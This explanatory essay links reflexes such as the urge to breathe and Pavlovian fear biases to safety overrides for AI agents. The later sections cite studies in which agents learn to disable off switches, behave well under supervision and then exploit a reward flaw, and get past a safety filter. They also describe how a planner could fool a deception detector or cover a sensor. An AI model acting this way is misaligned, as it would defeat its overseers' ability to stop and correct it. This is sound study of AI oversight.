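People can decide to stop breathing, but a hardwired response normally makes them start again before they come to harm. The trigger is also built in, so the urge to breathe doesn't depend on a learned cue. This response is a useful case because physiologists know what triggers it and people sometimes override it by accident.

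The brainstem usually controls breathing automatically, though the cortex can override it for a while. During a breath-hold, the body uses up oxygen and produces carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more acidic. Sensors in the brainstem detect this change. Other sensors, in the arteries of the neck, respond to carbon dioxide and low oxygen, but they react strongly to oxygen only after it has fallen a long way. As carbon dioxide rises, the person feels a growing need for air, and the diaphragm begins to contract involuntarily. Most people start breathing again within a minute or two, while they still have enough oxygen to stay conscious.

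The urge to breathe tracks carbon dioxide more closely than the lack of oxygen that does the damage. This normally works well because carbon dioxide rises as oxygen falls. At high altitude, however, oxygen can fall without a rise in carbon dioxide. A pilot in a cabin losing pressure continues to breathe out carbon dioxide while taking in too little oxygen, and may become confused and pass out without ever feeling short of breath.

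Swimmers can also separate the two. If something a swimmer does before going underwater lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood, the level has further to rise before the urge to breathe becomes hard to resist. The swimmer gains very little oxygen, because a healthy person's blood at rest already carries almost as much as it can. The swimmer may then run out of oxygen first and lose consciousness with little or no warning.

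An unconscious person can't hold their breath, so at that point a second response takes over and the brainstem restarts breathing. On land this usually saves the person's life, but underwater it draws water into the lungs, and the swimmer drowns unless someone intervenes immediately. The victims include fit and experienced swimmers in shallow pools, so public-health and swimming organizations warn against prolonged or competitive breath-holding underwater.

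These swimmers change the signal that triggers the urge to breathe, so the urge comes too late. This doesn't take exceptional willpower, and they need not be trying to disable a protective response. A swimmer may only want to cover a greater distance, and may believe that the preparation has stored extra oxygen. The plan seems to the swimmer to be working, because the discomfort that would normally stop the swim has not appeared.

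### What makes a response hard to plan around?

Speed is one advantage a hardwired response can have over a plan. People's quickest glances at a cue that signals a reward, for example, begin before they can use what they know about where to look. Someone who expects the cue can prepare for it or keep it out of sight, but once it appears, deliberation is too slow to prevent the first glance.

It also matters whether the response controls the muscles directly or only makes an action more attractive. Early in a breath-hold, the need for air is a discomfort that the person can weigh against a reason to continue. If the person passes out, breathing restarts without a decision that planning could influence. Freezing comes close to direct control in the rats that apparently knew how to avoid a shock but stayed frozen.

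Direct control is of little use if the planner can tamper with the trigger. People can avoid a learned cue, think about it differently or learn something new about it. A built-in trigger is harder to change, but the breath-hold case shows that it can still be tampered with if it measures a substitute for the danger. If the urge to breathe depended on oxygen alone, a swimmer could delay it only by having more oxygen or using it more slowly, and either would make the dive safer. Pain from icy water is harder to evade because the cold that causes it also threatens the hand.

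Pruning works differently because it affects which plans a person considers. Someone who feels an urge to withdraw can still ask whether to resist it, but if they stop thinking a plan through at the first large loss, they don't discover the gain beyond it and so have no reason to resist. The people in these experiments did sometimes look past a loss. Writing out every sequence on paper would also reveal the better ones, though a person would first have to suspect that they had missed something.

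## What happens when hardwired responses are built into artificial agents?

Researchers have to infer how strongly a Pavlovian response influences an animal or a person, but in an artificial agent they can set the strength and count what the agent gains and loses. Mahajan and colleagues did this with fear to find out whether a built-in tendency to withdraw from pain helps an agent while it is still learning.

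An ordinary reward learner adds rewards and punishments into a single total, so a large enough reward makes up for any injury on the way to it. This works if the agent can recover from its early losses, but not if one of them could destroy it.

### A separate memory for pain

The simulated agent has two learning systems. The instrumental system learns action values, Q, from the whole outcome, R, which is positive for a reward and negative for pain. The Pavlovian system registers only the pain, p:

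p = −min(R, 0)

A painful outcome of −0.1 therefore counts as 0.1, and a reward counts as 0. From this signal the system learns V_p, the pain to expect from the agent's current position onwards:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + η[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

Here s is the current position, s′ is the next one, η is the learning rate, and γ (gamma) makes distant pain count slightly less. The agent scores its possible actions as follows, and a softmax rule chooses between them:

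Withdrawing: (1 − ω)Q + ωV_p

Any other action: (1 − ω)Q

The 2006 pigeon model had much the same form, but in it expected food promoted pecking, rather than expected pain promoting withdrawal. Suppose that continuing is worth 0.5 to the agent, withdrawing is worth 0.3, and the expected pain is 0.2. At ω = 0.1, continuing scores 0.45 and withdrawing scores 0.29. At ω = 0.5 the scores are equal, and at ω = 0.9 withdrawing scores higher, at 0.21 to 0.05.

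Mahajan and colleagues stress that a later reward, however large, cannot erase this memory of pain. The memory can still fade, because V_p falls whenever the agent passes through a place without being hurt. A large enough reward can also outweigh the fear when the agent chooses, because it raises Q. The fear system is therefore only a soft limit on losses, as they acknowledge.

In a maze, the direction of withdrawal depends on where the agent is, so Mahajan and colleagues first trained an agent in the same maze with the punishments but no reward, and treated the moves it learned as hardwired. They intended this training as a stand-in for evolution. It gives the agent an advantage over animals, because its reflexes fit the exact maze in which it will be tested, while theirs fit the places where their ancestors lived.

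### Safer and slower, then worse at both

The main simulation used a grid with the start in one corner and a goal worth 1 in the opposite corner. Some squares in between caused a pain of 0.1. The agent moved as intended 90% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. Each episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and it had 1,000 episodes to learn. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over those episodes, and efficiency by the total number of steps.

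As they raised ω from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent suffered less pain but took more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures. Fear now outweighed the attraction of the goal, so the agent wandered until it happened to reach the goal.

The turning point was different in a second maze, which had three routes with different amounts of pain. There, raising ω made the agent safer up to about 0.7. Beyond that, it spent more of its time on the longest, painless route and tried to stay on safe squares while it searched for the goal. The agent could slip on any move, so the extra steps gave it more chances to land on a painful square. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this resembles anxiety severe enough to be harmful.

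A fearful agent can avoid a painful path so often that it has few chances to learn that the reward is worth the pain. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm held a reward of 1, but even the safest path to the larger reward caused at least 0.5 of pain. After discounting for delay, the right arm was still slightly better, and an agent without the fear system went to the two arms about equally often. As ω increased, the agent went right less often, and the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the path that led to it.

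### Letting fear fade

A constant ω treats the thousandth episode like the first. Mahajan and colleagues therefore built a version in which ω follows uncertainty. It keeps a running average, Ω (capital omega), of how surprising outcomes have been, using the size of the instrumental prediction error, |δ|. With their settings for the main grid, the rules are

Ω ← 0.94Ω + 0.06|δ|

ω = 6.5Ω, up to a maximum of 1

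Fear influences the agent more when outcomes surprise it, and less as it learns what to expect. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and much faster. Its ω settled at about 0.42 because the random slips kept some outcomes surprising.

The rule treats good and bad surprises alike, so a good surprise can increase the influence of fear more than a painful one does. In the mazes, Ω starts at zero. A first surprise of 1, such as finding the goal by chance, would raise ω from 0 to 0.39, while a first painful square would raise it to only 0.04.

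Mahajan and colleagues also chose the numbers in these rules separately for each maze, searching for those that best balanced safety and speed, so they claim only that some settings improve the balance. The main comparison tested this tuned agent against only three fixed weights. Adding an agent with ω fixed at 0.42 would separate the benefit of changing ω from the benefit of finding a good value for it.

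### Jellyfish and electric shocks

To see whether people regulate fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues tested 28 healthy adults in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colors, and the participant had about two seconds to touch it or pull the hand back. The right response reduced the chance of a painful shock to 20%, and the wrong one raised it to 80%. For two of the colors, though, the chance was 50% whichever response the participant made during the first half of the trials.

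| Jellyfish | Trials 1–120 | Trials 121–240 |
|---|---|---|
| First color | Touching is right | Touching is right |
| Second color | Withdrawing is right | Withdrawing is right |
| Third color | No response helps | Touching is right |
| Fourth color | No response helps | Withdrawing is right |

Participants received 89 shocks on average. Responding at random would lead to an average of 120, and always responding correctly would lead to 66, so people learned the task but were far from perfect.

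If fear promotes withdrawal, people should pull back from jellyfish that they ought to touch, especially while outcomes are uncertain. The simple measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of this kind. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a mistaken withdrawal might come from fear or from trying something out. People also generally tended to touch, which could have hidden the bias toward withdrawal.

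They then compared four models of the participants' choices. The first only learned action values. The second added a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, the third added a fixed Pavlovian bias, and the fourth made this bias vary with uncertainty. The fourth model predicted the data best, including when the researchers fitted reaction times along with choices. Adding the constant preference improved the predictions most, followed by changing ω from fixed to flexible.

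This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Uncertainty only decreased during the session, so anything else that changed with time, such as getting used to the shocks, could look like fading fear. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include cues that become less certain. In their formula, a falling ω weakens the fear term but also gives the learned values more weight, which makes choices more consistent. People who became less erratic with practice would also produce a similar pattern, and none of the four models accounted for that. Recordings of skin conductance and muscle activity might have helped, but movement made them too noisy to use.

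### Changing the goal or changing the behavior

Mahajan and colleagues concede that an agent might behave this way without a fear system, since a purely instrumental learner that weighs punishment more heavily could do much the same. In the T-maze, ignoring delay, the right arm is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the left arm 0.1. If the agent counted pain 1.8 times as heavily, the two arms would be worth the same, and with any higher weight it would go left. The researchers still prefer the fear system as an account of the brain, because much more is known about where the brain processes fear than about where it might scale punishments.

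The two designs should behave differently when withdrawing causes the pain. If a jellyfish gives a shock unless touched, a learner that only weighs pain more heavily should be quicker to touch it, while a learner with a Pavlovian bias should pull back and get hurt. The pigeons in the food-and-shock experiment made a similar mistake when they failed to peck even though pecking would have prevented a shock. The mazes can't distinguish the two designs, because withdrawing there usually reduces pain. The jellyfish task could, but its simple measures showed no reliable bias.

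Mahajan and Seymour draw this distinction more generally in their October 2026 review. Some safe learning methods change what the agent tries to achieve, while others change only how it explores. In their terms, the first kind finds the correct solution to an approximate problem, and the second finds an approximate solution to the correct problem.

Suppose a robot can take a risky route that earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise, or a safe route that always earns 3. The risky route earns 7 on average, so an ordinary learner takes it. The objective can be changed to conditional value at risk, which is the average of only the worst outcomes. If the robot considers the worst 10%, the risky route scores −20 and the safe one 3, so it takes the safe one. Another approach limits expected losses. The risky route loses 2 on average, so with a limit of 1 the robot could take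 it at most half the time.

A learner can also be pessimistic about its own future choices, by assuming that it will sometimes take the worst available action instead of the best. Mahajan and Seymour describe work by Zorowitz and colleagues showing that this assumption spreads fear to situations far from the danger, as happens in anxiety. An optimistic learner assumes that it will turn back in time, so it has no reason to fear those situations.

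A Pavlovian bias is one way to change how an agent explores. Others include giving the agent demonstrations, starting it with low expectations of unfamiliar places, and adding a bonus for actions whose results it can predict. These methods tend to need less computation than conditional value at risk, which requires the agent to learn the whole range of possible outcomes. But a built-in bias can be wrong for the task and may persist after a dangerous place has become safe.

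The division is less clear in practice. In the main grid, ω never fell below 0.42, so fear kept shaping the agent's behavior after learning had largely finished. Someone who saw only the agent's final route could not easily tell whether it had a different goal or a biased way of pursuing the usual one.

Both kinds of method seem to make learning slower. According to Mahajan and Seymour, theoretical work has found that learners take longer to learn about rewards when limits on losses are tighter, and need more experience when they are more sensitive to risk. They infer that the trade-off between safety and efficiency may be fundamental, though it has not been shown for every method.

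### Robots with two controllers

Engineers had already tried separating reward from punishment. MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017, learns one set of action values for reward and another for punishment, and combines them to choose an action. Wang and colleagues extended it in 2018 and 2021 to robots that navigate from camera images and laser scans. Their system adjusts the weights of the reward and punishment controllers to suit the robot's situation. Mahajan and Seymour report that a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot learned to avoid pain early on, which helped it reach its goal later in a variety of mazes.

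These robots have a separate memory for punishment but not, strictly, a Pavlovian response. The punishment controller learns which action prevents harm, so it could learn to approach an object if that avoided damage. In Mahajan and colleagues' agent, by contrast, expected pain can only promote a fixed set of withdrawals. The success of MaxPain therefore supports keeping punishment separate, but is little evidence for or against hardwiring the response to it.

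### Agents that follow radio cues

Two 2026 papers, by largely the same Italian team, gave simulated agents a bias towards some places and away from others. In both, four agents, such as drones, search a 24-by-36 grid for a hidden radio beacon. Doorways, which the papers call gates, are good cues because they lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon. Areas without GPS are bad cues because agents lose track of their position there.

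Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, gave agents a reward of 5 for entering a gate and a penalty of 5 for entering an area without GPS. They compared agents with a Pavlovian bias, planning, both or neither across 60 simulation runs. The biased agents became competent much earlier than those that learned only from the consequences of their actions, and agents with both did best.

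Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, raised the reward and penalty to 8 and let each agent shift between habit and planning according to which had been more reliable. The score of each move was

Q + |V| if the move led into a gate from an area without a line of sight

Q − |V| if the move led into an area without GPS

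Q otherwise

V is the Pavlovian value of the agent's current position. Over 40 runs, the full version settled on an efficient route after about 200 episodes, sooner than the others. It also eventually relied less on planning than agents without the bias did. Shan and colleagues explain that the bias kept agents out of unpredictable areas, which made their habits more reliable.

Learning sets the strength of this bias but not its direction. The formula uses the absolute value of V, so the bias towards a gate is as strong when the agent is in a very bad position as when it is in a very good one. This is close to a hardwired response in animals, because the designers decide in advance what the agent is biased to approach or avoid.

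Comparing versions with and without each part shows what the part adds to this design, but not whether a Pavlovian bias is better than other ways of learning safely, because neither team tested a learner with a limit on its losses, the fear system of Mahajan and colleagues, or MaxPain. Shan and colleagues also assumed that the agents had already learned what the cues meant. An ordinary learner might do equally well if it received the same information as starting values.

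The cues in these simulations were also always right. Gates helped and areas without GPS caused trouble, so the bias never worked against the task. A test equivalent to the omission schedule would add a gate that leads away from the beacon, or put the only good route through an area without GPS. Without such a test, the results show how a well-chosen bias helps, but not how much a mistaken one would hurt performance.

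### When something overrides the agent

In all of these designs, one part of the agent changes what another part would have done. The second part then learns from the result and might learn to avoid situations where this happens. The same problem arises when a person or a safety device takes control of a machine.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied this problem formally. They imagined a human operator who sometimes presses a button to stop a robot from doing harm. A robot that expects a reward for carrying on may learn to prevent the interruption. They wanted robots that neither avoid nor seek interruptions, so that interruptions in training would not change what the robots finally learn.

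They proved that one standard method, Q-learning, already has this property, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change. The two methods differ in how they value the next situation:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the action actually taken next

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to almost any kind of override. A Markov decision process, the usual description of a learning task, consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and the rewards. Langlois and Everitt add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Normally this equals the policy's probability of choosing a, but under an override it can differ. This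 addition can describe an operator with a stop button, a damaged motor or a constraint on movement, and it would also fit a reflex that takes over from a plan.

A hypothetical delivery robot can earn a reward of 10 by driving through a corridor or 7 by going around. A supervisor stops it in the corridor half the time, and it then earns nothing. The robot could disable the stop switch before it sets off, which would take time and reduce its reward for the corridor to 9. If delay is not discounted, the two methods eventually arrive at these values.

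| Option | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through the corridor | 10 | 5 |
| Go around | 7 | 7 |
| Disable the switch, then use the corridor | 9 | 9 |

The Q-learner drives into the corridor and lets the supervisor stop it, although this route earns only 5 on average. Each time it is stopped, it learns that stopping earns nothing, but its estimate for driving on stays at 10. The Sarsa learner includes the stops in its estimate for the corridor, so it disables the switch. If it couldn't reach the switch, it would go around the corridor.

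The Q-learner's indifference depends on two conditions. First, it has to record the action the robot carried out, not the one the learner chose. If it recorded each stop as a result of driving on, it would treat the override as part of the environment and learn to avoid it. Second, it has to try every action in every situation often enough to learn its value. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time, the learner would never learn the value of driving on.

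Langlois and Everitt confirmed the pattern in small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it on the way to its goal. Agents trained with Sarsa disabled the switch, as did agents trained with an evolutionary method that scores each policy only by its total reward. Agents trained with Q-learning left it alone. So did agents trained with a variant of Sarsa, because its updates used the next action the agent's own policy would have chosen, whether or not the agent carried it out.

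A second grid world showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. An agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, but many of its moves then became random. Agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those trained with the methods that disabled the switch avoided it. A learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage to its own control, unless the designer records the two differently.

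A third experiment added a supervisor who checked the agent's behavior in a simulation before allowing it to act for real. The reward scheme had a flaw that the agent could exploit. Q-learning tried to exploit it both in the simulation and for real, so the supervisor kept stopping it and it earned little reward. The evolutionary method learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw afterwards, and earned the most. Langlois and Everitt say the low-earning agent is arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious. They also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to get past a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

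This analysis also applies to the fearful agent in the mazes. Its instrumental system uses Q-learning, so it values each action as if fear would not interfere later, and it has no incentive to avoid places just because they trigger withdrawal. With Sarsa, it would give lower values to actions that lead to later withdrawals and might learn to avoid whatever triggers them. But strong fear undermines the second condition, because an agent that almost never enters the right arm of the T-maze learns little about the reward there.

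Later work has made the overrides more realistic. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the model to drones that see only part of their surroundings and may have several supervisors. The original model described only which action the agent carried out at each moment. The extension adds a rule for when a supervisor hands back control, based on what has happened so far and how long the override has lasted.

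A robot can also learn from being overridden. In *MILE* (2025), a robot that doesn't know its reward starts with an imperfect policy, and a human can take over at any step. The human decides whether to take over without seeing what the robot is about to do. The robot records its own action, the human's action if there was one, and what happened next, then uses these records to improve its policy. A robot that ignored takeovers would lose this information. The difficulty is learning what the human wanted without also learning to prevent takeovers.

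An agent that plans has a reason to avoid overrides if its model of the world predicts them, because any plan likely to trigger one will have a lower expected reward. If the model leaves them out, the agent will plan as the Q-learner does and keep running into them.

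## Would hardwired responses make dependable safety overrides in brain-like AGI?

A safety override is a built-in response meant to stop or redirect an agent whatever its current plan. Someone designing one for a brain-like AGI could copy a reflex, an innate drive or a signal that trains other parts of the system. What the response does determines whether a planner has a reason to get around it.

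### Reflexes, drives and teaching signals

A reflex forces an action. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, and an unconscious person starts breathing again. A planner can only foresee a reflex and try to keep it from triggering, so the reflex is an obstacle to its plans.

An innate drive, such as hunger or the aversion to pain, makes some situations good or bad for the agent without specifying any movement. The agent learns what leads to those situations and plans to reach or avoid them, so the drive gives it a goal. Better planning makes it easier for the agent to get around a reflex, but also helps it satisfy a drive more effectively. However, the drive may reward something slightly different from what the designer wanted, and then better planning makes the problem worse.

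A teaching signal mainly changes what other systems learn. Dopamine plays this role in PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), a model that O'Reilly and colleagues introduced in 2007 and Mollick and colleagues extended in 2020. One part of the model learns to expect a reward at the moment it arrives, and another learns to respond to earlier cues. Together they drive the dopamine signal, which trains the system that selects actions. The model is Pavlovian in that it learns what predicts reward, but its main output is a teaching signal rather than a movement such as approach or withdrawal.

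| Design | Effect as a robot's hand nears a hot stove | What a capable planner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | The arm pulls back | Keep the reflex from triggering, for example by covering the heat sensor |
| Drive | Plans that involve touching the stove become less attractive | Look for any way to avoid the penalty, including ways the designer didn't intend |
| Teaching signal | The robot becomes less likely to reach for the stove next time | Little in the moment, though it can influence what the robot experiences and so what it learns |

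Pain in people triggers a reflex that pulls the hand back, creates a drive to avoid the stove, and changes the person's habits. A designer could build any one of these without the others, but only the reflex can stop an agent that has already settled on a plan. The experiments with pigeons, rats and go/no-go tasks are mainly evidence about reflexes and similar biases, while the best-known proposal for built-in guardrails in AI is closer to a drive.

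### How a thought leads to action in Byrnes's model

Steven Byrnes's model of the brain includes reflexes, drives and teaching signals. He presents it as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. In January 2026, he revised the posts that describe it.

The process begins with a thought, which for Byrnes means whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, such as recalling a taste or planning to call a bakery. He calls this part of the brain the Thought Generator. What people sense and have learned about the world limits the thoughts they can have. They can imagine a cat on an empty desk, but they can't make themselves see one there.

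The Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, then respond to the thought. Each estimates one signal that the Steering Subsystem is about to produce, such as the signal for a sweet taste, salivation or the release of a stress hormone. Byrnes calls these estimates together a "scorecard". A thought can be about anything, but the scorecard always covers the same signals, so circuits that use it could evolve.

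One entry in the scorecard is a guess at how good or bad the thought is overall. Byrnes calls this quality valence, a word that go/no-go researchers use for cues. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on to produce the actual valence, and it can use the learned guess or override it. On this account, the salt-deprived rats had learned to guess that the salt lever meant something bad, but their hardwired circuits combined a prediction of salt with the body's need for it and produced a positive valence instead.

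Byrnes suspects that the brain often mixes the two, as in a weighted average:

valence = (1 − k) × learned guess + k × hardwired estimate

Suppose the learned guess for a salty drink is −0.6 and the hardwired estimate is 0.8. With k at 0, the circuits defer completely to the learned guess and the valence is −0.6. With k at 0.5 it is 0.1, and with k at 1 it is 0.8. k works like the Pavlovian weight ω, except that it affects which thoughts persist rather than the choice of movement. Each signal can have its own k, so the circuits might defer on valence while overriding the prediction for goosebumps.

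A thought with positive valence persists and can start to control the muscles, while one with negative valence disappears and another takes its place. Someone can compare going to the gym with going to a café in this way, by thinking of one and then the other.

Finally, the hardwired circuits correct the predictors. Byrnes's first bite of the cake set off a stronger response than his predictors had estimated, and the error trained them to respond to the idea of eating it. The idea alone now has positive valence, and so do plans that make eating the cake more likely. So a simple innate response to taste can lead someone to drop hints to their family before a birthday.

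The hardwired circuits can also act without any of this, as when a mouse flees a looming shape. Byrnes thinks such direct reflexes make sense when a response has to work from birth or when a single failure could be fatal.

This arrangement is appealing for safety because the circuits can respond to a plan before the agent carries it out. Byrnes gives the example of a nauseous person who phones a bakery to order a cake for next week. The thought carries a weak prediction of eating, so placing the order feels slightly unpleasant, but the person can still do it. Byrnes argues that rats and mice rely only on overall valence for decisions whose effects are more than a few seconds away, but that specific predictions, such as that of an imminent taste, play at least some part in people's longer plans. If so, an alarm tied to one specific prediction would be strongest just before a harmful act and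 weaker while the agent was planning it.

### What a hardwired circuit can recognize

The mouse's looming detector is in its brainstem, which has its own simple visual system. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have put it in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome can't specify which cells will come to represent an expanding dark shape, or whether any will. The same is true of debt, popularity and soy sauce, so hardwired circuits have no direct access to these concepts.

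Deception is also a learned concept. Suppose a designer wanted a reflex that stopped an AGI whenever it planned to deceive someone. The designer could not connect the reflex to "deception" in advance, and would need a learned detector. In Byrnes's model, a predictor learns from a signal that shows afterwards whether it was right. Taste buds provide that signal for sweetness, but no sensor provides it for deception. People would have to correct the detector, and could do so only for deceptions they discovered. Each deception they missed would train the detector to treat similar plans as harmless.

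Another difficulty is that an AGI could influence an alarm through its own thoughts. People can cry on command by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, because a predictor has learned that such thoughts tend to come before tears. An AGI might also form a harmful plan without having the thoughts that set off the alarm, much as a salesperson can mislead a customer while thinking of it as building excitement.

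In Byrnes's account, this control is limited because only the hardwired signals train people's predictors, so people can't adjust them at will. He considers this a sensible way to keep the brain from learning to reward itself for nothing.

### One machine, not two agents

In Byrnes's model, the Learning Subsystem can't sustain a thought that the Steering Subsystem rejects, and the Steering Subsystem has no understanding of the world and no plans of its own. He compares them to "two interconnected gears in a single machine" and warns against picturing a clever planner trying to outwit a primitive guard.

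Suppose an agent thinks of surgically altering its own Steering Subsystem. The predictors reduce this thought to a scorecard, the hardwired circuits process the scorecard, and the result might be strongly positive valence. The agent would then go ahead, without needing to bypass the hardwired circuits, because their own output would have motivated the plan.

The same reasoning applies to inner conflict. Byrnes traces both a hunger striker's urge to eat and their desire for freedom to innate drives, although people may say the desire for freedom comes from reason. He argues that learning and planning need something to aim at, and points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

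But the hunger striker's desires for food and freedom are not evenly matched. Someone who makes a public promise or removes food from the house is almost certainly acting on the desire for freedom. Byrnes explains that such plans require people to think about themselves, which makes them think about how others see them and so brings in social instincts such as pride.

If he is right, a safety override that works like hunger here, as a momentary urge, is at a disadvantage against a drive that uses foresight. An aversion to deceiving people would be more dependable if the agent wanted to keep it and planned ahead to avoid temptation, as the people in the precommitment experiments did.

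### The case for built-in guardrails

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued for years that AI systems should have hardwired objectives. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an "intrinsic cost" module. Byrnes quotes the relevant passages in a reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort in its present situation or a predicted one. Fire, physical overload and low energy would raise the cost, while being near happy people could lower it. A separate, trainable part would learn to predict future costs.

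LeCun insists that the cost module must be immutable, so that learning can't cause the agent to drift towards bad behavior. But he also lets a "configurator" modulate the costs so that the agent behaves differently at different times. If learning or planning could influence the configurator, the agent might be able to weaken a guardrail without changing the cost module.

In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a 2025 LinkedIn post, he responded to a proposal by fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton that AI should have something like maternal instincts. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he described hardwired guardrails as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans" and considered two essential, submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton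 urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of his simpler guardrails, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

The design was still much the same in April 2026, when LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, described an agent that searches for actions by predicting their results. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and guardrail costs apply at each step on the way. A simple way to write this is

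total cost = task cost of the final state + sum of the guardrail costs at each step

Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife straight past a person or take a longer path around them. The direct path has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5, for a total of 7. The longer path has a task cost of 4 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes it. If the task became urgent and the longer path's task cost rose to 8, the robot would carry the knife past the person. A constraint that forbids guardrail violations would prevent this. LeCun's slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, and the difference matters most when a task is important.

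This design has advantages over a reflex. The robot doesn't have to hurt anyone to learn that it shouldn't, and the guardrail rules out a bad plan before the robot moves. LeCun also applies guardrails at several levels of planning, so they could affect the choice of a route as well as each movement along it. But guardrails depend on the robot's predictions. If the robot doesn't expect anyone to be behind a door, the guardrail won't stop it from swinging the knife through the doorway.

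*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, March 2026) proposes a different role for hardwiring, in a fixed controller that determines when an agent should observe, explore, plan or act. Signals such as pain, heights and looming objects could trigger it. The controller doesn't issue movements itself, but it can give targets or internal rewards to the parts of the system that learn and act. It also connects and disconnects those parts, so it could in principle cut a planner off from the motors.

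Dupoux and colleagues suggest finding the hardwired controller by simulated evolution rather than writing it by hand, running many artificial lifetimes and keeping the designs that do best. People would write only the measure of success and the environments, so they would have to inspect the controller to find out what they had built. The researchers call for audits of the controller and a way to intervene in it, because greater freedom to learn makes an agent harder to control. They also warn that an agent guided by internal signals might pursue those signals at the expense of what they stand for, as people do in addiction.

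LeCun remains unworried about the wider risk. In October 2026, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blamed recent incidents on poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the enclosed environments where AI agents are supposed to run. In one of these incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". Better sandboxes would help whatever happened inside the agent, so his argument supports containing agents from the outside, which may also be necessary for agents with guardrails.

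### Byrnes's reply to LeCun

Byrnes accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to safe AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the cost module. Some of LeCun's examples could make the AI less safe. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to take control of its power supply so that nobody can keep it uncharged. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Treating the robot well would not be enough, because a robot that cooperates only to get what it wants may stop cooperating when circumstances change.

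Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the module would not be a simple fix either. An AI might need curiosity to learn at all, although Byrnes writes in his series that designers could probably turn it off once the AI knew enough about the world. Many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would still give the AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

LeCun's paper describes empathy only briefly, so Byrnes had to guess how it would work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Designers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and place it in the cost module. If the robot then strapped people to beds and kept them on a heroin drip, and they thanked it for the drug, the network might give the scene an excellent score.

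Freezing the network prevents it from changing, but doesn't help it judge scenes unlike those in its training. The trainable part that anticipates future costs has the same weakness. The AI would also tend to find both parts' mistakes, because it plans by searching for whatever has the lowest predicted cost. Byrnes imagines an AI that likes films of happy people, edits its own, and discovers that certain odd textures score better than real happiness.

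A rough calculation shows how much search can matter. Suppose a detector misses 1% of harmful plans. If the planner considers a single harmful plan, the chance that it gets through is 1%. If it considers 100 versions, and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

With 500 versions, it is more than 99%. Versions of one plan would have a lot in common, so their chances would not be independent and the true figures could be much lower. But a planner that learned what the detector missed could do better than chance.

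The objection is strongest against empathy and submission, which nobody knows how to specify. It is weaker against LeCun's simple guardrails, because engineers can measure how fast an arm is moving and how close it is to a person, and can test the system in many kitchens. LeCun could also answer that evolution gave people social instincts, and that most people are reasonably kind. Byrnes agrees that this proves some set of drives can work. But people also have selfish drives, which sometimes override the kinder ones, and he considers how the kinder ones work an open problem.

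### Can the trigger detect the danger?

An override works only if something triggers it at the right time. Heat, excessive force and looming objects are good triggers because a simple sensor can detect them. Dupoux and colleagues observe that many natural triggers use crude computations. Infants' preference for faces, for example, is a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a light background. Such a detector is easy to build but also easy to fool. Deception, or a plan to escape human control, may have no simple pattern to detect.

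Designers have an option that evolution lacked. A genome has to specify its circuits before the animal has learned anything, but an engineer could train an AGI first, then train a detector for the internal activity that accompanies deception and connect it to a hardwired stop. The engineer would need examples of deception that people had caught or staged, and the activity might change as the AGI continued to learn. The stop could still protect well against familiar kinds of deception, and the engineer could retrain the detector as people found new ones.

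### Can the planner change the trigger?

A circuit that nobody can modify still depends on its inputs. Swimmers who lower their carbon dioxide before a dive don't alter the brainstem's breathing circuits, but they feel the urge to breathe too late. A robot could likewise cover a sensor, or it could ask another machine to perform the forbidden step. LeCun's requirement that the cost module be immutable would stop the robot from rewriting the module, but not from doing either of these things.

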